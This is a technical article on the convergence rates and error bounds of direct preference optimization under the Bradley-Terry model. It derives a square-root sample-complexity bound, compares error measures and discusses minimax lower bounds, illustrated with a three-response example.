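# How Fast Direct Preference Optimization Converges: Sample Complexity and Error Bounds under the Bradley-Terry Model

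## DPO as logistic regression, and what a convergence rate measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human preferences. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then raises the model's probability of the marked responses relative to the others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores, whereas DPO needs only one supervised loss.

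Human comparisons cost money, so it helps to know how many pairs DPO needs before collecting a dataset. One way to answer this is with a convergence rate, which describes how fast some error shrinks as the number of pairs, $n$, grows. Published rates for DPO and its variants range from $1/n$ to $n^{-1/4}$, and much of that spread arises because papers measure different errors.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

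Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r^*(x,y)$ for the reward, a number that stands for how good annotators find the response. Nobody observes the reward directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects it to choices that people can observe:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $y_1$ therefore equal the difference of the two rewards. The probability of preferring $y_1$ is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each reward plus independent standard Gumbel noise and picks the response with the larger total. Only differences in reward matter, so shifting every reward for a given prompt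 by the same amount leaves all preferences unchanged.

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a model's probability distribution over responses. RLHF and DPO share the goal of maximizing

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r^*(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The temperature $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving. The maximizer has a closed form,

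$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve for the reward, which gives $r^* = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and substitute it into the objective. What remains is $J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

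The same expression for the reward leads to DPO. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. That leaves a preference probability in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$L_n(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right),$$

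with $y^w$ the preferred response and $y^l$ the other one. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Conventions differ here: Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$ and multiply by it afterwards, which matters when one copies constants from one paper to another.

### Log-linear policies

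Most of the theory concerns log-linear policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y'))},$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds the $d$ parameters. Suppose the reference policy belongs to this class and has parameter $\theta_0$. Let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^w) - \phi(x_i,y_i^l)$ be the feature difference of pair $i$. The normalizing sums cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

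$$L_n(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1+\exp(-\beta(\theta-\theta_0)^\top z_i)\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept and with coefficient vector $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$. The loss is convex in $\theta$. As the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, fitting a linear reward model $r(x,y) = \omega^\top\phi(x,y)$ to preferences is also logistic regression on feature differences, with coefficient vector $\omega$. If the true reward has this form, matching the two coefficient vectors gives the target of DPO:

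$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{\omega}{\beta}.$$

An error in the reward parameter is thus multiplied by $1/\beta$ in the policy parameter. At $\beta = 0.1$, the error is ten times as large in the policy parameter, although the predicted preferences are identical.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this relation in which the reward and the policy may have different features. They require a linear reward, a reference policy in the log-linear class, and reward features that are linear combinations of the policy features. When the reference lies outside the class, one subtracts a known offset for each pair, $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l))$, inside the sigmoid. (Nika and colleagues omit the $\beta$, but the algebra requires it.) The optimal policy then generally falls outside the class too,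 because it reweights the reference.

For a language model, theorists usually take $\phi$ to be the input to the network's last layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The analogy is exact only for one-token responses. In a longer response, the model normalizes its probabilities at every token, and those normalizing sums depend on the response, so they do not cancel when two responses are compared.

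### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a single prompt has responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with its own feature: $\phi(a) = (1,0,0)$, $\phi(b) = (0,1,0)$, $\phi(c) = (0,0,1)$. Let the true rewards be $1$, $0$ and $-1$, so $\omega = (1,0,-1)$, and let the reference policy be uniform, so $\theta_0 = (0,0,0)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\theta^* = (2,0,-2)$, and the optimal policy produces $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ in 73% of comparisons and $a$ to $c$ in 88%. A label in favor of $a$ over $b$ adds $\log(1+e^{-0.5(\theta_a-\theta_b)})$ to the loss.

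Adding the same number to all three parameters changes no probability, so no amount of data can determine their average. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and Chowdhury and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the parameters to sum to zero. This works in the example, but with other features the data may leave a different direction undetermined, and the constraint then doesn't remove the ambiguity.

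### The standard assumptions

1. **Independent pairs.** The $n$ comparisons are independent of one another, and each label follows the Bradley-Terry model given its prompt and responses. Within a pair, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume two independent draws from one policy, while Zhu and colleagues allow any joint distribution.
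2. **Bounded features.** Every feature vector has norm at most 1, so a feature difference has norm at most 2.
3. **Bounded parameters.** All parameters, including $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$, lie in a ball of radius $B$. Together with bounded features, this keeps the log-odds between $-4\beta B$ and $4\beta B$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 5$, for instance, no preference probability can leave the range from 12% to 88%.
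4. **Informative data covariance.** The matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ satisfies $v^\top\Sigma v \ge \lambda\|v\|^2$ for some $\lambda > 0$ and every direction $v$ in which the parameters can vary.
5. **Realizable target.** The optimal policy $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_{\theta^*}$ for some $\theta^*$ in the ball.

Suppose the annotators in the example see the three possible pairs equally often. Then $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue 0 along $(1,1,1)$, which the sum-to-zero constraint excludes, and eigenvalue 1 in every direction orthogonal to it, so $\lambda = 1$. If the two responses are instead drawn independently and uniformly, they are identical a third of the time. Those pairs carry no information, so $\lambda$ falls to $2/3$.

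### The sampling policy is not the reference policy

The sampling policy produces the responses that annotators compare, so it determines $\Sigma$. The reference policy enters the loss through $\theta_0$, which helps determine $\theta^*$. In the example, showing $c$ less often changes $\Sigma$ but not $\theta^*$. Using a different reference policy changes $\theta^*$ without affecting $\Sigma$.

Many papers, like the basic recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, use one model as both the sampling policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues also note that practitioners like to reuse public preference datasets. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a reference policy by maximizing the likelihood of the preferred responses, so it is at best an approximation of the sampling policy. In online DPO, the two policies differ by design. *Understanding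 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) lets the sampling distribution depend on the policy being trained, so successive pairs are no longer independent.

Under the assumptions above, DPO's estimate is a maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta^*$. Given a pair, the probability of the label depends on $\theta^*$ but not on the policy that sampled the pair, so minimizing the loss maximizes the likelihood of the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that the estimate is not strictly a maximum likelihood estimate because the pairs come from the reference policy and not from $\pi^*$. The sampling policy does affect how precise the estimate is, and it can leave some directions undetermined.

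### Five errors

Let $\hat\theta$ be the minimizer of the DPO loss and $\hat\pi$ its policy. A rate may refer to any of the following.

- **Euclidean parameter error** is $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2$, the plain distance between the parameters.
- **Data-weighted parameter error** is $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}$. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the root-mean-square error of the predicted log-odds over the kind of pairs in the dataset. Theorems often use the sample average of $zz^\top$ for $\Sigma$ and add a small multiple of the identity matrix.
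- **Excess logistic risk** is the expected loss of $\hat\theta$ on a new labeled pair, minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach.
- **Regularized gap** is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, which by the earlier identity equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$.
- **Unregularized gap** is the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ in expected reward, with no KL term.

The two parameter errors can differ greatly when some responses are rare in the data. Suppose 98% of the comparisons in the example are between $a$ and $b$, and the two pairs with $c$ make up 1% each. An error of Euclidean length 1 that misplaces $c$ relative to $a$ and $b$ then has a data-weighted length of only 0.17. The Euclidean error is at most the data-weighted error divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues need an invertible covariance matrix for their Euclidean rate.

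Excess logistic risk measures error in predicting labels. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate it to preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess risk. They caution that high accuracy does not show that the model generates better text, since both responses in a pair can become less probable even as the preferred one gains relative to the other.

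The unregularized gap depends on which policy $\hat\pi$ is compared with. Chowdhury and colleagues use $\pi^*$, the optimum of the regularized objective. Their gap can be negative, because a policy further from the reference may earn more reward than $\pi^*$. Nika and colleagues use the policy that maximizes reward without the KL penalty. At a fixed $\beta$, their gap generally does not go to zero even with unlimited data, because $\pi^*$ itself earns less reward than that policy.

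These errors behave differently in the example. Suppose all three pairs are equally common and DPO returns $\hat\theta = (1.7, 0.3, -2)$. The last column shows the estimate halfway between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

| Error | $\hat\theta = (1.7, 0.3, -2)$ | $\hat\theta = (1.85, 0.15, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean parameter error | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Data-weighted parameter error | 0.424 | 0.212 |
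| Excess logistic risk | 0.0042 | 0.0010 |
| Regularized gap | 0.0125 | 0.0027 |
| Unregularized gap, against $\pi^*$ | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Unregularized gap, against the reward maximizer | 0.233 | 0.187 |

The excess risk and the regularized gap are both smallest at $\theta^*$ and grow with the square of the parameter error near it, so halving that error cuts them to about a quarter. Expected reward does not have a minimum at $\theta^*$, so its gap against $\pi^*$ falls by roughly half. Its gap against the reward maximizer cannot fall below 0.149 as $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$.

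### Squared errors and training steps

A squared error of order $1/n$ is the same result as an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. Zhu and colleagues state a data-weighted error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for reward learning, and Chowdhury and colleagues state the same order for DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which they give a lower bound of $d/n$ on DPO's estimation error. This bound matches the other two results when read as a squared error.

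A rate can also look faster than it is when the bound is on a squared error. Xu and colleagues study a variant of DPO that guards against shifts in the preference distribution, and they prove a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ on its squared Euclidean error. The error itself therefore shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ they prove for ordinary DPO in the data-weighted norm. Halving the error takes sixteen times as many pairs at the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, compared with four times as many at $n^{-1/2}$.

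"Convergence" also has a second meaning, in which the dataset stays fixed and the number of training steps grows. Nika and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps of projected gradient descent, the squared data-weighted distance to the minimizer of the empirical loss is at most of order $\frac{1}{\beta}(1-\beta/n)^t$. The decay is exponential, but its destination is $\hat\theta$ and not $\theta^*$. By the triangle inequality,

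$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le \|\theta_t-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma + \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma.$$

More training steps shrink the first term on the right, but only more or better-chosen pairs shrink the second. In this bound, a larger dataset also slows optimization. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 10,000 pairs, the guaranteed squared distance takes about 100,000 steps to fall by a factor of $e$, ignoring constants that the theorem omits. Statistical rates for DPO usually leave out optimization error by assuming that training has reached $\hat\theta$ exactly.

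## Deriving the error bound for the learned parameters

Under the standard assumptions, DPO's data-weighted parameter error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Xu and colleagues prove this with explicit constants. Let $\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ be the data covariance of the pairs actually collected, and let $\delta$ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Then for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

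$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{4\beta^2}{\gamma^2 n}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)+2\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

From here on, $\lambda$ denotes a ridge term, a small multiple of the identity matrix added to the covariance. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which assumption 4 bounds from below, is written $\lambda_{\min}$.

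The bound is easier to read with $\gamma=\beta^2 s$, where $s=\sigma'(4\beta B)$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest log-odds that the assumptions allow. Without the ridge term it becomes

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{4}{\beta s}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

High confidence is cheap. Lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million has the same effect as adding about 11 parameters to $d$.

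The argument goes back to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which covers items without features, such as chess players or search results. Zhu and colleagues extended it to rewards that are linear in arbitrary features. Chowdhury and colleagues then applied it to DPO and describe their result as the first error bound for the method. Their theorem allows for randomly flipped labels. When the flip rate is zero, it gives a bound of the same order as the one above, with unspecified constants.

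Chowdhury and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the quantity called $s$ here, which omits the factor $\beta^2$, so their bound contains $1/(\gamma\beta)$ where Xu and colleagues have $\beta/\gamma$. Zhu and colleagues' lemma for pairs uses the exponent $LB$ in its $\gamma$, where $L$ is the largest feature norm. A feature difference can have norm $2L$, so the exponent should be $2LB$, as it is in their later theorem on rankings.

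### The gradient at the true parameter

The proof treats the compared pairs as fixed and only the labels as random. Let $u_i$ be the feature difference of pair $i$ in the order in which the annotator saw the two responses. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i=\sigma(\beta(\theta^*-\theta_0)^\top u_i)$ be the probability that $\ell_i=1$. The vector $u_i$ equals either $z_i$ or $-z_i$, so both give the same covariance matrix. Differentiating the DPO loss at $\theta^*$ gives

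$$\nabla L_n(\theta^*)=-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-p_i)\,u_i.$$

Every term in this sum has mean zero because $\ell_i$ has mean $p_i$. This step assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the target is realizable. If either assumption failed, $\ell_i-p_i$ would have a nonzero mean for some pairs, and collecting more labels for those pairs would not remove this bias.

The next task is to bound the length of the gradient. The proof measures it in the norm of the inverse matrix $(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which gives more weight to directions with little data. Because the labels are independent, the cross terms vanish from the expected squared length, which leaves

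$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|^2_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}=\frac{\beta^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i^\top(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u_i\;\le\;\frac{\beta^2}{4n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\Sigma\big]\;\le\;\frac{\beta^2d}{4n}.$$

The first inequality holds because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds $1/4$. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, the trace equals $\sum_j\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$. Each fraction is at most 1, so the trace is at most $d$, which gives the factor $d$ in the final bound.

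A bound on the average does not rule out occasional long gradients. Since $\ell_i-p_i$ has mean zero and lies between $-1$ and $1$, its tails are no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian variable. Xu and colleagues therefore apply a tail inequality for quadratic forms in such variables, which gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|^2_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\le\frac{\beta^2}{n}\Big(d+2\sqrt{d\log\tfrac1\delta}+2\log\tfrac1\delta\Big)\le\frac{4\beta^2}{n}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

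So far the proof has used no bound on the features or the parameters, and it has not required the covariance to be invertible.

### The curvature of the loss

A small gradient at $\theta^*$ does not by itself place the minimizer close by. If the loss were almost flat, its minimum could lie far away. The second derivative of the loss shows how flat it can be:

$$\nabla^2L_n(\theta)=\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'\big(\beta(\theta-\theta_0)^\top u_i\big)\,u_iu_i^\top .$$

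The slope $\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\sigma(-t)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, 0.105 when the log-odds are 2, and 0.0025 when they are 6. Comparisons whose outcome is almost certain therefore add very little curvature to the loss.

Bounded features and bounded parameters limit the log-odds, so the slope is at least $s$ for every pair and every $\theta$ in the ball. It follows that

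$$v^\top\nabla^2L_n(\theta)\,v\;\ge\;\gamma\,v^\top\hat\Sigma v\qquad\text{for every direction }v.$$

Xu and colleagues also rely on $\theta_0$ lying in the ball, although they do not list this among their assumptions. The log-linear form of the policy matters too, because it makes the log-odds linear in $\theta$, whereas a neural policy would add a second term to the Hessian, and that term can be negative.

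### Combining the two

Let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. By Taylor's theorem, some point $\tilde\theta$ between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$L_n(\hat\theta)-L_n(\theta^*)-\nabla L_n(\theta^*)^\top\Delta=\tfrac12\Delta^\top\nabla^2L_n(\tilde\theta)\Delta\;\ge\;\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|^2_{\hat\Sigma}.$$

Realizability enters a second time at this point. Since $\theta^*$ lies in the ball over which DPO minimizes, $L_n(\hat\theta)\le L_n(\theta^*)$. Dropping that nonpositive difference and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

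$$\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|^2_{\hat\Sigma}\;\le\;-\nabla L_n(\theta^*)^\top\Delta\;\le\;\|\nabla L_n(\theta^*)\|_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}.$$

To have the same norm on both sides, add $\frac{\gamma\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|_2^2$ to the left and its upper bound $2\gamma\lambda B^2$ to the right. That upper bound holds because two points in a ball of radius $B$ are at most $2B$ apart. Write $e=\|\Delta\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}$ for the error and insert the bound on the gradient:

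$$e^2\le a\,e+4\lambda B^2,\qquad a=\frac2\gamma\sqrt{\frac{4\beta^2}{n}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)}.$$

Solving this quadratic inequality gives $e\le\sqrt{a^2+8\lambda B^2}$, which is the bound stated at the start.

Without a ridge term, two changes reduce the constant 4 in the simplified bound to 1, while the rate stays the same. First, each $\ell_i-p_i$ takes only two values, exactly 1 apart, so Hoeffding's lemma halves the bound on the gradient. Second, replacing $L_n(\hat\theta)\le L_n(\theta^*)$ with the first-order condition for a minimum over a convex set, $\nabla L_n(\hat\theta)^\top\Delta\le0$, removes another factor of 2.

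The effect of $\beta$ on the bound depends on what is held fixed. With $B$ and the true parameter fixed, the bound scales like $e^\beta/\beta$, which blows up both as $\beta$ approaches 0 and as it becomes large. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from this that $\beta$ needs proper tuning. If the true reward is fixed instead, $\theta^*-\theta_0=\omega/\beta$ shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and the preference probabilities do not change. If the ball is then centered at $\theta_0$ with the smallest possible radius, $\|\omega\|/\beta$, the largest log-odds are $2\|\omega\|$ for every $\beta$, so the bound depends on $\beta$ only through the factor $1/\beta$. The distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$ also scales as $1/\beta$, so the bound on the error relative to that distance is independent of $\beta$.

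### Directions without data

Only the conversion to Euclidean error, which divides the bound by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma)}$, requires assumption 4, that the data inform every direction in which the parameters can vary. The bound in the data-weighted norm holds without it because that norm gives no weight to errors in uninformed directions. The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma)$ depends only on the prompts and responses, so developers can compute it before they pay for any labels.

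Suppose the annotators in the three-response example compare only $a$ and $b$. The labels then determine $\theta_a-\theta_b$ but give no information about $c$. If $\theta^*=(2,0,-2)$, DPO with the sum-to-zero constraint might return $\hat\theta=(1,-1,0)$. This estimate matches $\theta_a^*-\theta_b^*$ exactly, so its data-weighted error is 0. However, its Euclidean error is 2.45, and it ranks $c$ above $b$ although annotators would prefer $b$.

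The ridge term gives such directions a small weight $\lambda$. It appears only in the norm that measures the error, and DPO's training loss contains no corresponding penalty. In the example, the error in the ridge norm is $2.45\sqrt\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues both suggest a $\lambda$ of order $d/n$ for singular covariances. In the bound of Xu and colleagues, the choice

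$$\lambda=\frac{2\beta^2(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2B^2n}$$

makes the two terms under the root equal, which raises the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt2$ compared with no ridge.

With this choice, the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows because the weight on the uninformed direction goes to zero. The error in that direction need not shrink, since DPO learns nothing about $c$. For a direction with no data at all, the theorem guarantees only that the squared error is at most $8B^2$ plus a positive term, which is weaker than the $4B^2$ bound that the ball alone gives.

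The ridge is also unnecessary for bounding only the data-weighted error. The theorem holds for every positive $\lambda$, so letting $\lambda$ go to zero yields the simplified bound even when $\hat\Sigma$ is singular. Zhu and colleagues more cautiously allow $\lambda=0$ only if the covariance is invertible or the constraint on the parameters excludes the directions the data don't inform. These conditions matter for the Euclidean error but not for the data-weighted error. The ridge is useful in later calculations that invert the covariance matrix, such as bounding the error for a response that the data hardly cover.

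A ridge can also reduce the effective dimension. The proof still works with the trace $\sum_j\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$ in place of $d$, and the trace may be much smaller than $d$ when many eigenvalues are tiny. For example, if 100 of 4,096 eigenvalues equal 0.01 and the rest equal one millionth, the trace is about 139 with $\lambda=0.0001$. Language models may well have many tiny eigenvalues, since Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. However, the ridge adds the term $2\lambda B^2$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows unless $\lambda$ does.

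*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this additive term. For linear rewards, it instead multiplies the $\sqrt{d/n}$ term by $1+\lambda/\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma)$. This result requires $\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma)>0$, but setting $\lambda=0$ then removes the additive term from the older bounds too. The paper therefore improves at most the constants in the linear case. It focuses mainly on nonlinear rewards.

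### The large-sample limit

Classical statistics offers a check on the result. With $d$ fixed, $\theta^*$ inside the ball and every direction informed, a maximum likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian for large $n$, and its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information divided by $n$. The Fisher information is the expected Hessian of the loss at the truth. For DPO this gives

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\to\;\mathcal N\Big(0,\;\frac1{\beta^2}\Big(\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big]\Big)^{-1}\Big),$$

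where $p$ is the true probability that the annotator prefers the first response in a pair. Under a sum-to-zero constraint, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. The probability $p$ depends only on the true reward, so $\beta$ enters only through the factor $1/\beta^2$.

Zhu and colleagues state the corresponding limit for reward learning from rankings of $K$ responses. At $K=2$, their full-ranking estimator is identical to their estimator that splits rankings into pairs, but their formulas give different variances for the two. The formula for the pair-splitting estimator gives the correct variance, while the full-ranking formula gives half of it because it counts each pair of responses twice.

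In the three-response example with all pairs equally common and $\beta=0.5$, the limit gives an expected squared error of about $49.9/n$, so the typical error with 1,000 pairs is 0.22. The estimate $(1.85,0.15,-2)$ from the earlier table has an error of 0.212, which is about what one would expect from 1,000 pairs.

The limit has the same dependence on $d$, $n$ and $\beta$ as the finite-sample bound. Since $p(1-p)$ lies between $s$ and $1/4$, the expected squared data-weighted error is asymptotically between

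$$\frac{4d}{\beta^2n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d}{\beta^2s\,n}.$$

The square of the finite-sample bound contains $1/s^2$ instead of $1/s$. A nearly certain comparison adds little curvature to the loss, but its label also varies little, and in the limit these two effects partly offset each other. The proof treats them separately, assuming the smallest possible curvature and the largest possible label noise. As a result, the bound can be far larger than the typical error when $\beta B$ is large. However, it holds at every sample size, whereas the Gaussian limit does not give the number of pairs needed for it to be accurate.

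### Why no estimator beats the square-root rate

A different loss might use the same labels more efficiently than DPO does. Minimax lower bounds limit how much better it could do, because they bound from below the error of every possible estimator on the problem that is hardest for it. The lower bound by Shi, Song and colleagues mentioned earlier applies only to DPO, so it doesn't show whether another method could do better.

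Shah and colleagues consider $d$ items that people compare in pairs fixed in advance. This corresponds to DPO with a single prompt, $d$ responses and a separate feature for each response, as in the three-response example. Their noise scale, which makes choices more random as it grows, corresponds to $1/\beta$. In DPO's terms, they show that every estimator $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\sup_{\theta^*}\,\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\hat\Sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{c\,d}{\zeta\beta^2n},\qquad\zeta=\frac{1}{4\,\sigma'(2\beta B)},$$

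where $c$ is a universal constant and $B$ now bounds each entry of $\theta^*-\theta_0$. For a fixed $\beta B$, this matches the squared upper bound in $d$, $n$ and $\beta$. DPO's rate is therefore optimal up to a constant.

The proof reduces estimation to identifying which of $M$ candidate parameters generated a set of $n$ labels. An estimator whose error is less than half the distance between any two candidates would identify the right one. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, shows that identification usually fails if the candidates' label distributions are too similar. Reliable identification requires a KL divergence between these distributions at least comparable to $\log M$.

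Shah and colleagues construct about $e^{0.3d}$ candidates whose squared data-weighted distances from one another lie between $0.01\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^2$. There is room for so many because each of the $d$ coordinates can move up or down separately. For any two candidates, the KL divergence between the distributions of all $n$ labels is at most $\zeta\beta^2n\varepsilon^2$. They then set

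$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{0.01\,d}{\zeta\beta^2n},$$

which makes the divergence at most $0.01d$, far below $\log M\approx0.3d$. No one can reliably tell the candidates apart, so every estimator must make a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ on at least one of them. (This construction needs $d>9$. For smaller $d$, three candidates are enough.)

The candidates must also satisfy the bound $B$, so the result applies only when $n$ is large enough that they are close together. If annotators compare all pairs of $d$ responses equally often, the required $n$ is of order $d^2/(\zeta\beta^2B^2)$.

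The two bounds do not show how much of the factor $1/s$ is necessary when log-odds are large, because the upper bound rises exponentially with $\beta B$ while the lower bound falls. Some dependence on $B$ is unavoidable, though. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error grows without limit if $B$ can be arbitrarily large, because finite data cannot precisely determine probabilities that are extremely close to 0 or 1.

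In the same setting, the squared Euclidean error has a higher lower bound, of order $d^2/(\beta^2n)$, however the pairs are chosen in advance. Each of the $n$ comparisons involves two responses, so a response appears in only $2n/d$ comparisons on average, and its parameter then has a squared error of order $d/(\beta^2n)$. Summing over the $d$ parameters gives the bound. A Euclidean bound whose only explicit rate is $\sqrt{d/n}$ can therefore contain another factor of $\sqrt d$ through $\lambda_{\min}$. With $d$ separate features, this eigenvalue cannot exceed $2/(d-1)$ even after excluding the all-ones direction.

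These results are for the worst case over all parameters within the bound. Learning could be faster when more is known about the reward, for instance that only a few features matter.

A more recent lower bound shows what happens when the sampling policy rarely produces some of the responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, consider a learner that receives $n$ independent pairs from a fixed base policy. They again use one prompt with $d$ responses and a separate feature for each. If the true parameter can lie at a distance of up to $R$ from the base policy's parameter, measured as the sum of absolute differences, then for every estimator the worst-case expected error satisfies

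$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1\;\gtrsim\;d\sqrt{\frac{e^R}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ omits constant factors. The theorem's first line gives the condition for this result as $p>1$, where $p$ is the order of the norm, but the discussion that follows makes clear that it should be $p=1$.

In their example, the base policy gives almost all its probability to one response and about $e^{-R}$ to each of the others. The dataset contains only about $2ne^{-R}$ useful comparisons for each rare response. Ignoring $\beta$, each rare response's parameter has an error of order $\sqrt{e^R/n}$, and summing about $d$ of these errors gives the bound. Because the sum of absolute errors is at most $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean error, the Euclidean error must be at least of order $\sqrt{de^R/n}$. The data-weighted error is only of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, since it gives the rare responses little weight. The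 upper bound for DPO therefore holds here too, even though most of the parameters are poorly estimated.

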